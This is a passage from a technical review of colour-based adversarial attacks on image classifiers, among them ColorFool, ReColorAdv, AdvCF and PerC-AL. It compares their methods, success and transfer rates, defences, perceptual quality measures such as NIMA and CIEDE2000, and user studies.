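- Rounding to 3 bits leaves eight levels per colour channel, about 36 steps apart on the scale from 0 to 255. A change of 2 is usually lost in the rounding, whereas a change of 40 always reaches a different level. Here size matters more than frequency, and ColorFool's changes are usually larger than those of norm-bounded attacks.
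- JPEG divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block by its average and a set of coarser and finer wave patterns. It stores the averages fairly accurately and rounds the fine patterns heavily. A uniform colour shift changes mainly the averages.

The same filters can help detect an attack. A detector classifies the picture before and after filtering, adds up the differences between the two sets of label scores, and flags the picture if the total exceeds a threshold. Filters easily remove adversarial noise, which tends to change the scores a lot. For scene pictures made to fool ResNet50, 75% of ColorFool's images and 73% of the hue-shift images escaped detection, compared with 5% for the Basic Iterative Method and 1% for DeepFool. JPEG was generally the most effective filter for detection.

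ColorFool may be harder to detect than these figures indicate. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues set a separate threshold for each filter strength, chosen so that each would flag 5% of ordinary training pictures. A detector that combines all the thresholds will flag more than 5% of ordinary pictures, so some of the 25% of ColorFool images it caught may have been false alarms of the kind that ordinary pictures also trigger. The detector compares label scores, so "undetectable" here has no bearing on whether a person would see anything odd.

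Removing the colour is a more direct countermeasure. Zhao and colleagues ran images from four colour attacks, including ColorFool, through a JPEG filter, a median filter, a random resizing and a conversion to grey. The colour attacks withstood the first three better than norm-bounded attacks did, but were more vulnerable to the conversion to grey. That fits the design of ColorFool, which hardly changes lightness, so the recoloured image and the original look almost the same in grey. However, converting images to grey also removes any help scene classifiers got from the colours of real beaches and forests.

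### Adversarial training on CIFAR-10

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues tested trained defences only on CIFAR-10's small object pictures, using ResNet110, a deeper member of the ResNet family. The first defence, Prototype Conformity Loss, trains the network to keep its internal representations of different classes apart. The second combines this with adversarial training on images from the Basic Iterative Method.

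| Attack | Success with ordinary training | Success with Prototype Conformity Loss | Success with both defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Iterative Method | 96.9% | 56.0% | 50.0% |
| Hue shift | 86.7% | 89.6% | 96.6% |
| ColorFool | 99.4% | 100% | 99.9% |

The defences roughly halved the success of the attack they were designed for but did nothing against ColorFool. The hue shift became more successful, in line with the later results of Hsiung and colleagues and Kihara and colleagues. Neither defence used recoloured pictures, so the experiment doesn't rule out that training could help. We also learn little from it about the semantic limits, because the version without them did just as well, and a segmentation network is unlikely to find much vegetation or sky in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels.

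### Do the images look natural?

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues claim that ColorFool's main advantage over the hue shift is that its images look natural. They support this with example pictures and an automatic score, but did not ask viewers to judge the images. They do not claim that the changes are too small to notice, and their images often differ greatly from the originals.

Their score comes from a neural network that Talebi and Milanfar introduced in *NIMA* (2017), short for neural image assessment. It predicts how people would rate a photograph's appeal from 1 to 10. Here it was trained on AVA, about 255,000 photographs from online photo contests, which amateur photographers had rated for aesthetic quality. Models trained on AVA tend to give scores close to the overall average of 5.5, so even noticeable differences between pictures may produce small differences in score. Researchers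 still use NIMA, and *AesDistill* (2026), a paper on colour enhancement, lists it among 12 aesthetic measures.

The table gives the mean scores for images made to fool ResNet50.

| Images | Private-Places365 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.02 | 4.91 | 5.23 |
| Basic Iterative Method | 4.88 | 4.90 | 4.88 |
| Hue shift | 5.05 | 5.01 | 4.80 |
| ColorFool without semantic limits | 5.24 | 5.05 | 5.24 |
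| ColorFool | 5.22 | 5.04 | 5.24 |

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that ColorFool does not harm perceived image quality. On scenes, however, ColorFool's images get a higher average NIMA score than the untouched photographs, 5.22 against 5.02. Recolouring cannot make a real photograph more natural, so the score must reflect something else, perhaps the more vivid colours that win photo contests.

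The NIMA scores provide no evidence that ColorFool's semantic limits keep colours natural, which is their purpose. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues say that the version without the limits produces unrealistic colours, yet it scores 5.24 on scenes, slightly more than the full attack's 5.22. NIMA also scores the hue shift above unaltered scenes, although the same researchers say that it severely distorts the colours. Either NIMA cannot detect unnatural colours or the limits make no difference to how natural the colours look.

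It is also unclear how much these differences mean. The paper reports only averages and gives the standard deviations as typically 4.4. Scores from 1 to 10 with an average of 5.02 can have a standard deviation of at most about 4.5, and only if every picture scores either 1 or 10. A model whose scores cluster near the middle could not produce a standard deviation of 4.4, so the figure is probably a mistake or describes something else.

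NIMA made more sense for the Pixel Privacy task, where the aim was an appealing picture and visible enhancement was welcome. Even for that task, Liu and colleagues planned to have a small panel of computer vision experts inspect the pictures on which entries' scores differed most. Fazlija and colleagues later criticised using automatic quality scores instead of asking people.

*Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, nonetheless repeats the claim in a stronger form, describing ColorFool as manipulating colours "while remaining undetected by humans". Readers could easily take this to mean that people had looked for the changes and failed to find them, but the original work did not test that.

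Zhao and colleagues did ask people, but about which altered pictures they would find more acceptable to share on a site such as Facebook. They used 222 ImageNet pictures on which ColorFool and three other colour attacks had all fooled at least one unseen classifier, with the attacks adjusted to have similar transfer rates. Online workers saw an original picture above two altered versions and chose between the two. Each picture was judged by the ten workers who had done best on control questions.

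| ColorFool compared with | Share of choices that went to ColorFool |
|---|---|
| AdvCF | 39.9% |
| ReColorAdv | 30.3% |
| cAdv | 26.0% |

ColorFool lost to all three. AdvCF is Zhao and colleagues' own attack, so they had an interest in the result, but AdvCF also lost clearly to the other two. Viewers could compare each image with the original and judge how far the colours had moved, so the test does not measure whether a ColorFool image looks natural on its own. The test also used pictures of objects, and the ranking might differ for scenes.

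Zhao and colleagues inspected the images and found that ColorFool often gave unrealistic colours to things outside its protected categories. Bricks, bread and dogs, for example, come in fewer colours than walls and curtains. The same problem should affect scenes. The 60 private categories include beaches and ski slopes, but sand and snow are not protected, so ColorFool may turn the sand purple while keeping the sky blue. Zhao and colleagues also noticed visible flaws where the segmentation network had misplaced a region's boundary.

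## ReColorAdv and AdvCF: optimising one colour change for the whole image

ColorFool relies on a segmentation network, whose mistakes degrade its images. *ALA* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sea that the network splits into two regions, which may then come out in different colours. ReColorAdv (2019) and AdvCF (Adversarial Color Filter, 2020) need no segmentation. Each applies a single rule for changing colours to the whole image, so pixels that match before the attack still match afterwards. Both find the rule by gradient descent, which requires white-box access, whereas ColorFool draws its colours at random.

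### One rule for every pixel

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, describe such a rule as a function f. An ordinary norm-bounded attack adds a separate amount to each pixel, turning (x₁, …, xₙ) into (x₁ + δ₁, …, xₙ + δₙ). A functional attack applies the same f to every pixel, producing (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)). For example, f might turn every red into a lighter red. Negatives and the hue-shift attack also apply one function of colour to the whole image. ColorFool does not, because its shift depends on the region as well as the colour.

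Like the hue shift, a single rule cannot add speckle to a plain wall. If f maps similar colours to similar colours, gradual shading also stays gradual. Edges usually survive, but one disappears if f gives, for example, a beige wall and the brown curtain beside it the same new colour. f could also make a faint stain conspicuous by increasing the difference between two almost identical greys. Both attacks therefore put further limits on f. Even with these limits, if a car and the sky are the same blue, the attack has to change both or neither, because f cannot distinguish between objects.

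Laidlaw and Feizi argue that people notice a uniform change less than separate changes to each pixel, so a functional attack can move colours further. They also prove that combining the two kinds of change produces pictures that neither can produce alone. For example, a grey picture might have two pixels, both with intensity 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The uniform change might be limited to darkening or lightening the whole picture by 10%, and the separate changes to 0.03 per pixel. Darkening both pixels by 10% and then adding 0.03 to the first gives 0.48 and 0.45. Separate changes alone could not produce this result because the second pixel has moved by 0.05, and a uniform change alone would leave the two pixels equal.

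To choose f, both attacks calculate the classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. They work out how a small change to each parameter of f would affect this difference, adjust all the parameters to reduce it, and repeat. Once the difference is negative, the classifier gives a wrong label.

### ReColorAdv: a grid of colours

ReColorAdv treats each colour as a point in a three-dimensional space and lays a regular grid over that space. In RGB the grid has 25 points along each axis, about 10.6 intensity levels apart. The attack's parameters are the new colours of the grid points. Every other colour lies in a small box with eight grid points at its corners, and its new colour is the average of the corners' new colours, weighted by closeness (trilinear interpolation). For example, if a pixel's colour is a quarter of the way from one grid point to another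 that differs only in red, and the attack raises the red of the nearer point by 20 and that of the farther point by 12, the pixel's red rises by 18.

Laidlaw and Feizi limit f in two ways. The first is a hard limit on how far any colour may move along each axis. In RGB it is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 of the 255 levels, roughly three times the 8 levels that norm-bounded attacks usually allow. This rules out the strangest results of the hue shift. A blue sky of (100, 150, 230) can become at most 25 levels greener and 25 levels less blue, so blue remains its strongest channel. The limit protects greys less, since a grey wall of (130, 130, 130) could become (155, 105, 155), an obvious dull purple.

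The second limit encourages similar colours to move in similar ways but does not force them to. For every pair of neighbouring grid points, the attack measures the difference between their two movements. It adds up these differences, multiplies the total by 0.05, and minimises this penalty together with the classifier's lead. Laidlaw and Feizi first define smoothness as a fixed limit, but they use a penalty because a fixed limit is difficult to enforce during the search.

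They also tried several colour spaces. Distances in RGB match perceived differences poorly, and their RGB example has bright green blotches. They prefer CIELUV, a relative of Lab with lightness L and two colour axes, U and V. In CIELUV, the attack uses a grid with 16 points for lightness and 32 for each colour axis. With a finer lightness grid, it sometimes gave light and dark shades of one colour very different hues, such as turning the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

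The CIELUV limit is 0.06 on each axis, after rescaling all three to run from 0 to 1. The paper says this allows a change of 6 in L and 3 each in U and V, because people notice changes in colour more than changes in lightness. But its rescaling formula spreads U and V over 200 units each, and 0.06 of 200 is 12. If the formula is right, the attack could change U and V each by twice as much as L, the opposite of what the researchers intended, and the largest possible total change would be √(6² + 12² + 12²) = 18 units instead of about 7.

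The attack adjusts 49,152 numbers, three coordinates for each of the 16,384 points in the CIELUV grid, while a CIFAR-10 picture contains only 3,072. Many of the picture's 1,024 pixels have slightly different colours, so f can move them in different directions. On such small pictures, using one f for every pixel probably restricts the attack less than the distance limit and the smoothness penalty do. It restricts the attack much more on a large photograph, where many pixels share nearly the same colour.

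### ReColorAdv on CIFAR-10

Laidlaw and Feizi attacked ResNet-32, a convolutional network, with up to 300 gradient steps per picture. Besides ReColorAdv, they tested ordinary pixel changes of up to 8 levels and StAdv, which slightly bends outlines by moving pixels short distances. The table gives the network's accuracy under each attack after ordinary training and after three kinds of adversarial training. ReColorAdv uses CIELUV except where the table lists another colour space.

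| Attack | Ordinary training | Training on ReColorAdv | Training on pixel changes | Training on all three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 88.7% | 84.8% | 88.9% |
| ReColorAdv in RGB | 5.9% | 43.5% | 74.9% | 30.6% |
| ReColorAdv | 3.0% | 45.8% | 50.6% | 17.2% |
| Pixel changes | 0.0% | 5.7% | 30.6% | 7.3% |
| StAdv | 0.9% | 3.6% | 16.0% | 3.5% |
| ReColorAdv and pixel changes | 0.0% | 0.9% | 8.9% | 5.5% |
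| All three combined | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 3.6% |

ReColorAdv reduces the ordinary network's accuracy to nearly zero, although it is the weakest of the three attacks on that network. It contributes most when combined with other attacks against defended networks. After training on pixel changes, the network kept 50.6% accuracy under ReColorAdv and 30.6% under pixel changes, but only 8.9% under both together.

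Training on pixel changes protected the network from ReColorAdv slightly better than training on ReColorAdv itself. Similar training had been useless or harmful against the hue shift. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that the protection carries over because both attacks change the values of individual pixels. The hue shift does too, so the size of the change may matter more. ReColorAdv in RGB changes a channel's intensity by at most 25 levels, while the 120° hue shift lowered the red of the orange-brown pixel in the earlier example by 150.

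Converting the pictures to grey did not help. ReColorAdv can change lightness as well as colour, and it cut the accuracy of a network that Laidlaw and Feizi trained on grey pictures from 88.3% to 4.1%. Conversion to grey was more effective in later tests by Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), reported in *Adversarial Robustness Against Image Color Transformation within Parametric Filter Space*, an early version of the paper that compared ColorFool with three other colour attacks. However, they made their adversarial images without accounting for the conversion, whereas Laidlaw and Feizi attacked the grey-picture network directly. ReColorAdv still withstood the conversion best of the four attacks.

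Laidlaw and Feizi call the changes imperceptible and the altered images almost indistinguishable from the originals, but they did not test this on viewers. Their evidence is a set of example images and LPIPS, an automatic measure that compares a neural network's internal responses to two pictures. Combining ReColorAdv with pixel changes made the attack much stronger but hardly increased the LPIPS difference.

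Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, asked online workers how perceptible seven kinds of adversarial change, including recolouring, were at several strengths. LPIPS agreed well with their answers across all seven kinds. LPIPS is therefore a reasonable way to rank changes by visibility, but a good ranking doesn't establish that ReColorAdv's changes at the 2019 settings are too small to see.

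### AdvCF: a curve for each channel

AdvCF uses a simpler rule, borrowed from the "curves" tool in many photo-editing programs, which plots new intensity against old. Bending the red curve upwards in the middle, for example, adds red to pixels that already have a medium amount of it. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) first used such curves as an attack in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, then reworked that attack into AdvCF.

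The curve consists of K straight pieces of equal width, and each piece has a parameter θ. For an intensity x in piece k, on a scale from 0 to 1, the new intensity is

F(x) = (θ₁ + … + θₖ₋₁)/S + (K × x − (k − 1)) × θₖ/S

where S is the sum of all K parameters. The fraction θₖ/S is the share of the output range that piece k takes up. If all the parameters are equal, the curve is a straight diagonal and the picture doesn't change.

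Suppose K is 4 and the red curve's parameters are 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Their sum is 1.25, so the pieces take up 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 of the output range. A red intensity of 102 is 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is in the second piece. Its new value is 0.2 + (4 × 0.4 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.44, or about 112. If the green and blue curves stay straight, a grey wall changes as follows:

| Part of the wall | Before | After | Appearance |
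|---|---|---|---|
| In deep shadow | (51, 51, 51) | (41, 51, 51) | Slightly blue-green |
| In half-light | (128, 128, 128) | (153, 128, 128) | Pinkish |
| Overexposed | (255, 255, 255) | (255, 255, 255) | White, as before |

AdvCF's main experiments use 64 pieces. Zhao, Liu and Larson's first paper gives K parameters in total, which would mean one curve shared by all three channels. But a single rising curve could not tint a grey wall or turn a blue sky green, and Huang and colleagues report green skies and purple rivers from this attack. That suggests a separate curve for each channel, or 192 parameters, still far fewer than ReColorAdv's 49,152. The loss of flexibility may weaken the attack only slightly. When Laidlaw and Feizi limited ReColorAdv to a separate function for each RGB channel, the ordinary network's accuracy under a 100-step attack was 9.3%, compared with 8.2% for the full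 RGB version.

### How much do AdvCF's limits restrict colour?

The first version of the attack used a penalty that grew as the parameters moved away from 1/K. Without this penalty, the colours became unrealistic. AdvCF replaces it with a hard limit that keeps every parameter between 1/K and ε/K. Zhao and colleagues usually set ε to 16.

Because all the parameters are positive, each curve always rises. If one pixel has more red than another before the attack, it still has more afterwards, unless rounding makes the two equal. An edge can therefore fade within a channel but cannot reverse. Black and white never change. Overall brightness is less constrained, because the attack can raise one channel and lower another, which may make a dark object lighter than its surroundings.

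The limit on the parameters still allows very large changes. If the 13 darkest pieces of a curve have the highest permitted value, 16/64, and the other 51 have the lowest, 1/64, an intensity of 52 becomes 205, a change of 60% of the scale. White itself is protected, but colours only slightly darker can still change a lot. Snow in a photograph might be (240, 240, 240), and the limit would allow the attack to turn it purple by lowering its green to about 131 while leaving red and blue unchanged.

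These are extreme cases, and the attack may not need such strong curves to fool a classifier. But the limit doesn't guarantee that an image looks natural, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim that the changes are below threshold. They call their images "non-suspicious", meaning that the changes don't arouse suspicion in a viewer who can't compare the image with the original. This is close to "natural-looking" in this report's terms. Whether an image meets that standard depends on which objects have the colours that the curves change.

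Huang and colleagues tried to avoid strange colours by applying the same kind of curve only to the lightness channel of Lab. With a curve that always rises, their success rate was about 10% lower than that of other white-box unrestricted attacks. They then also allowed the curve to fall, so that a light area could become darker than an area in shadow. They argue that people accept this because real lighting varies so much. The change raised the success rate but made many pictures look unnatural, so they added limits on the range and spread of lightness.

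### Gradient descent compared with random search

Zhao and colleagues compared gradient descent with a version of AdvCF that draws the curve's parameters at random. Random search was much less successful, even with ten times as many trials. Dividing the curve into more pieces made gradient descent more successful but random search less so. Zhao and colleagues explain that successful curves become harder to find as the number of possible curves grows.

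Averaging probably contributes too. The first version's random search drew each parameter uniformly from 0 to 1. With 64 pieces, the high and low values largely cancel, so the middle of the curve typically moves by only about 9 of the 255 levels, and most random curves hardly change the picture. A gradient search can bend the whole curve by raising many neighbouring parameters together.

ColorFool avoids this problem by drawing only two numbers for each region, but it also gains little from more trials. In the first paper's test on Inception-V3, ColorFool's success rate rose only from 64.6% with 1,000 trials to 65.4% with 1,500. In the later paper, AdvCF fooled the same network on 88.7% of pictures and took about 12 seconds per picture, compared with 40 for ColorFool. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the success rates is unfair to ColorFool, which does not use the model's gradients.

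### Objects, scenes and transfer

AdvCF's success rate is the share of pictures whose label changes to any other label. On 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, it ranged from 88.7% on Inception-V3 to 99.5% on AlexNet. On 600 pictures from the 60 private scene categories, it was at least 98.0% on all four networks tested.

The next table compares how well scene pictures made to fool ResNet50 transfer to other classifiers. The figures for ColorFool and the hue shift come from Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, who used 3,000 pictures from the same categories.

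| Attack | Success on ResNet50 | Transfer to ResNet18 | Transfer to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorFool | 95.9% | 33.4% | 49.1% |
| Hue shift | 93.6% | 56.3% | 71.3% |
| Adversarial Color Enhancement | 99.0% | 30.5% | 49.0% |
| AdvCF | 98.7% | 63.6% | 76.5% |

AdvCF's images transferred far better than those of the first version, although both attacks use the same curves and succeed about equally often on ResNet50. AdvCF restricts the curves less, which allows stronger colour changes and probably explains much of the difference. The way transfer was measured may also contribute, because the first paper counted only pictures that both networks had initially given the same label. The high transfer rates of AdvCF and the hue shift fit the earlier suggestion that strong colour changes transfer best.

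Transfer between object classifiers was lower. Object pictures that AdvCF altered to fool ResNet50 changed 71.0% of AlexNet's labels but only 34.7% of VGG19's, 33.1% of DenseNet121's and 17.2% of Inception-V3's. An attacker with access only to ResNet50 would therefore fail to fool Inception-V3 on about five pictures out of six.

The allowed strength of the colour change also complicates comparisons with ReColorAdv. In the first paper, ReColorAdv fooled Inception-V3 on 79.3% of pictures with a limit of 16/255 and on 89.2% with a limit of 51/255, while Adversarial Color Enhancement reached 93.2%. For the second paper, Zhao and colleagues adjusted the attacks to transfer about equally well, which raised ReColorAdv's limit to 0.18, three times the original CIELUV value. At that limit, ReColorAdv succeeded on 90.0% of pictures, slightly more than AdvCF's 88.7%.

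### The user study

Zhao and colleagues used these adjusted attacks in their user study, so its results for ReColorAdv apply to much stronger changes than Laidlaw and Feizi had proposed. Online workers saw an original picture and chose which of two altered versions was more acceptable to share. The study had 346 workers, coincidentally the same number as the study by Fazlija and colleagues. The control questions showed two identical altered images, and the researchers kept the answers of the 262 most reliable workers.

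AdvCF did better than ColorFool, but the workers chose it over ReColorAdv only 32.9% of the time. They chose it over cAdv, an attack that uses a network trained to colour grey photographs, 32.0% of the time, and chose ReColorAdv over cAdv 44.3% of the time.

These results conflict with the first paper, which judged the curve attack's images smoother and more acceptable than those of ReColorAdv and cAdv. It based that judgement on example images and on the largest change to any pixel value, which was 46 levels for the curve attack and 97 for the stronger version of ReColorAdv. It recommended a user study but did not run one. The settings differed between the papers, so AdvCF's images may also have looked worse than those of the first version. Still, neither a smooth curve nor a lower maximum change was enough to make the workers prefer the curve attack's images.

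Zhao and colleagues think that people preferred ReColorAdv because it restricts colour more tightly than lightness, which makes its images look like faded photographs. This explanation relies on Laidlaw and Feizi's written description of the limits, which their formula contradicts. Still, ReColorAdv's resistance to grey conversion suggests that it changed lightness a good deal, whatever its limits were. AdvCF did better against cAdv when its new colours suited the objects in the picture.

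The workers had to choose one of the two images, even if they would have shared both or neither. The percentages therefore rank the attacks but don't measure how many images looked natural.

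## Perturbations limited by perceived colour difference

Most recoloured pictures are easy to tell from their originals side by side, because their designers cared more about natural colours than about small changes. Zhao, Liu and Larson tried to hide the changes altogether before they turned to colour curves in AdvCF. *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (2019) describes their two white-box attacks, which alter pixels individually and keep the perceived colour difference as small as possible. They measure each picture against its original, so calling the results imperceptible amounts to saying that the changes are too small to see when the two are compared.

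Norm-bounded attacks have the same aim but limit the change in RGB values, which match perceived differences poorly. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a bright green patch, RGB (15, 240, 15). They add random amounts between −15 and 15 to each pixel's green channel in one copy, and the same amounts to the blue channel in another. The two changes are the same size under every norm, but only the noise in the green channel is visible.

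### The CIEDE2000 formula

To measure perceived difference, both attacks use CIEDE2000, a formula that the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) published in 2001 to correct the uneven distances in Lab. It compares two colours by lightness, chroma and hue. Chroma is a colour's distance from grey, √(a² + b²), and hue is its direction from grey, given as an angle. In the notation of ISO/CIE's *Colorimetry* (2022), slightly simplified, the difference is

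ΔE = √[(ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R]

ΔL and ΔC are the differences in lightness and chroma, ΔH is the difference in hue converted from an angle to a distance, and R is a correction that matters mainly for blues. The divisors S_L, S_C and S_H depend on the colours themselves. For chroma, the divisor is

S_C = 1 + 0.045 × C

where C is the mean chroma of the two colours, after an adjustment that stretches the a axis for colours near grey. Suppose two colours differ in chroma by 5. If their mean chroma is 10, a dull colour, the divisor is 1.45 and the difference counts as about 3.4. If their mean chroma is 80, a vivid one, the divisor is 4.6 and the same difference counts as only 1.1. An attacker can therefore change the chroma of the vivid colour about three times as far for the same result.

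The hue divisor also grows with chroma. The lightness divisor is smallest at a lightness of 50, so a lightness difference of 5 counts as 5 for a mid-grey but as about 3 at a lightness of 95. *The CIEDE2000 Color-Difference Formula* (Sharma, Wu and Dalal, 2005) includes pairs of colours for checking software that implements the formula. One pair of near-greys is 0.9 units apart by Euclidean distance in Lab and one pair of strong blues is 2.1 units apart, but CIEDE2000 gives both a difference of exactly 1.

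*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for reading the result. People cannot see a difference below 1, need to look closely to see one between 1 and 2, and see one between 2 and 10 at a glance. By this rule, adding 15 to the green patch's green channel is visible at a glance, because it changes the colour by about 3.2 units, mostly through lightness. Adding 15 to its blue channel changes the colour by about 0.5 units, which is too little to see.

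### Adding colour difference to the Carlini-Wagner attack

The first attack, PerC-C&W, modifies a well-known attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the altered picture x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + λ × f(x′)

The first term is the squared L2 norm of the change in RGB. The second, f, is the correct label's lead in score, which ReColorAdv and AdvCF also reduce. PerC-C&W replaces the first term with C₂, the total colour difference over the picture:

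C₂ = √(ΔE₁² + ΔE₂² + … + ΔEₙ²)

where ΔE₁ is the CIEDE2000 difference between the old and new colours of the first pixel, and so on.

The best value of the weight λ varies from picture to picture. If λ is too small, the search keeps the colours close to the original but never fools the classifier, and if it is too large, the search changes the picture more than necessary. The attack therefore tries up to nine values for each picture, with up to 1,000 gradient steps per value.

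A further setting, κ, controls how confidently the network must misclassify the image. At κ = 0, the search need not continue once a wrong label has the highest score. At κ = 20, it continues until the wrong label's raw score is 20 points above the correct label's, so that the network assigns the wrong label a probability about 500 million times higher.

### Alternating between two goals

The second attack, PerC-AL, has no λ. It never pursues both goals in the same step:

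1. Start from the unaltered picture.
2. If the classifier still gives the correct label, take a gradient step that makes a wrong label more likely.
3. If the classifier already gives a wrong label, take a gradient step that reduces C₂.
4. Cut off any intensity outside the valid range and round to whole levels, so that the result is an ordinary image file.
5. Return to step 2 until the steps run out, then keep the picture with the smallest C₂ among those that fooled the classifier.

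The picture crosses back and forth over the boundary between the correct label and a wrong one. The steps shrink as the search proceeds, so the picture settles close to the boundary with little change in its colours. With 300 steps, PerC-AL found smaller colour differences than PerC-C&W did with 9 × 1,000 steps.

### Success and size of the changes

Zhao and colleagues attacked Inception-V3 with 1,000 ImageNet-style images, each 299 by 299 pixels. They did not test scene classifiers. For comparison, they ran the Basic Iterative Method, the original Carlini-Wagner attack and DDN, a faster attack that also minimises the L2 norm in RGB.

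The first three columns of figures below come from a test in which the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, and every attack succeeded on every picture. The last column comes from a test in which any wrong label would do, but κ was 40, and each attack succeeded on at least 98% of the pictures. The L2 norm uses intensities from 0 to 1, and the largest change is in levels out of 255. Dividing C₂ by 299, the square root of the number of pixels, gives a typical (root-mean-square) colour difference per pixel.

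| Attack | L2 norm in RGB | Largest change to any value | Colour difference per pixel | Colour difference per pixel at κ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Iterative Method | 2.51 | 1.6 | 1.06 | 1.93 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.92 | 8.5 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| DDN | 0.82 | 7.6 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| PerC-C&W | 1.22 | 15.6 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| PerC-AL | 1.13 | 17.0 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

PerC-AL's perturbations have roughly half the colour difference of DDN's, but their largest RGB change is more than twice as big. The perturbations described as "large" in the paper's title are large only compared with those of norm-bounded attacks, since the hue shift can change a channel by 150 levels.

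The lower colour differences confirm that the attacks work as designed, but they are weaker evidence about visibility, because Zhao and colleagues showed example pictures without testing whether viewers could see the changes. By the rule of thumb, a typical pixel in a Carlini-Wagner or DDN picture had already changed too little for people to see. Zhao and colleagues accept that their method may make little visible difference when perturbations are small, and expect it to matter more when the classifier is made to be confidently wrong. At κ = 40, they judge their own pictures more visually acceptable than the others, which is a weaker claim than saying the changes are imperceptible.

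A picture with a low average colour difference can also contain a visible flaw. If an attack changed only 89 of a picture's 89,401 pixels, each by 6 units, the colour difference would be 0.19 per pixel. If the changed pixels lay together, they could form a noticeable speck. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues make a similar objection to attacks that change a few pixels strongly.

Grey areas are a problem too, because the chroma divisor is close to 1 there, so the attack can change colours only slightly before the measured difference becomes large. Zhao and colleagues say that neither their attacks nor the RGB ones perform well in smooth areas of low saturation, such as a plain grey wall. As a partial remedy, they tried a version of PerC-AL that gives less weight to colour differences where neighbouring pixels already vary. This moved changes from smooth areas to textured ones, where people are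 less likely to see them.

### Filters and transfer

Zhao and colleagues tested the high-confidence pictures against JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of colour levels. The Basic Iterative Method's pictures survived best but had the most visible noise. Among the rest, PerC-C&W always did better than the original Carlini-Wagner attack, and PerC-AL did better than DDN. The PerC attacks probably did better because they make larger RGB changes, which are more likely to survive rounding.

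The attacks transferred poorly. The table shows what share of the pictures made to fool Inception-V3 at κ = 40 also fooled other networks. It counts only the 767 pictures that all four networks had classified correctly before they were altered.

| Attack | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Iterative Method | 6.3% | 10.6% | 4.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3.1% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| DDN | 3.1% | 5.7% | 2.4% |
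| PerC-C&W | 4.7% | 6.9% | 2.5% |
| PerC-AL | 4.3% | 7.2% | 2.4% |

One of the two new attacks has the highest rate in each column if the Basic Iterative Method is excluded, but the margins are small. On ResNet-152, PerC-C&W beats DDN by about one picture. AdvCF's object pictures transferred much better, although that test used a different source network and did not exclude pictures that the networks already misclassified.

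### Why the overall colours hardly change

Recolouring shifts the colours of many pixels in the same direction, which usually changes a picture's average colour and its histogram. PerC-C&W and PerC-AL change each pixel separately, so they can make one pixel bluer and its neighbour yellower and leave the average unchanged. Zhao and colleagues did not pursue recolouring in this paper because it allows too few possible changes for a strong attack.

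The mean change in a colour channel cannot exceed the L2 norm in the table divided by 299. For PerC-AL's norm of 1.13, this limit is just under one level out of 255, and the attack could reach it only by changing a single channel and shifting every pixel in it by the same amount. ReColorAdv's limit in RGB allows a shift of 25 levels.

The colour-averaging classifier from the first section would be hard to fool this way, because its answer changed only after the picture's mean b value fell by 3.6. On a plain wall with a lightness of 50, an a value of 4 and a b value of 10, that shift is about 2.8 CIEDE2000 units, which people would see at a glance. Inception-V3 gave a wrong label after changes of about 0.2 units per pixel. The attack is therefore probably exploiting the network's sensitivity to fine patterns, and its success is weak evidence about how much the network relies on overall colour.

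### Errors in the colour calculation

Rony and colleagues retested PerC-AL and found that its code calculated CIEDE2000 incorrectly, so its distances and gradients were wrong. Such mistakes are easy to make. Sharma and colleagues had already found errors in several published CIEDE2000 programs and in early versions of their own, and the original worked examples had not revealed any of them.

The retest used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and three ResNet-50 networks, two of them adversarially trained. PerC-AL's median colour distance over the whole picture was 3.42, compared with 1.39 for a Carlini-Wagner attack that Rony and colleagues adapted to CIEDE2000 and 0.63 for their new method. PerC-AL's wrong gradients may explain part of the gap. The errors also mean that the colour differences per pixel that Zhao and colleagues reported could be wrong, though their ranking of the attacks may still hold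 if they measured all of them with the same code.

Sharma and colleagues showed that the formula, even when coded correctly, jumps slightly when two colours lie on opposite sides of grey, and they warned against using it in gradient-based optimisation for this reason. For colours within 1 Lab unit of each other, the jump is at most about 0.012. This probably doesn't matter for attacks that make very small changes, and the success of Rony and colleagues' method suggests that the jump does little harm in practice.

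### From uniform patches to photographs

The CIEDE2000 formula is based on people's judgements of plain colour samples. ISO/CIE specify two uniform samples that touch along an edge, sit against a mid-grey background and together cover more than 4° of the visual field. On a screen with 0.25 mm pixels viewed from 60 cm, 4° is about 170 pixels. The attacks instead apply the formula to single pixels surrounded by other colours.

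The formula is also less certain for very small differences, and the attacks' typical differences per pixel are all well below 2 units. ISO/CIE note limits to its use below 2 units, and CIE's *Validity of Formulae for Predicting Small Colour Differences* (2019) tests it and four other formulas on nine new sets of judgements chosen with that range in mind.

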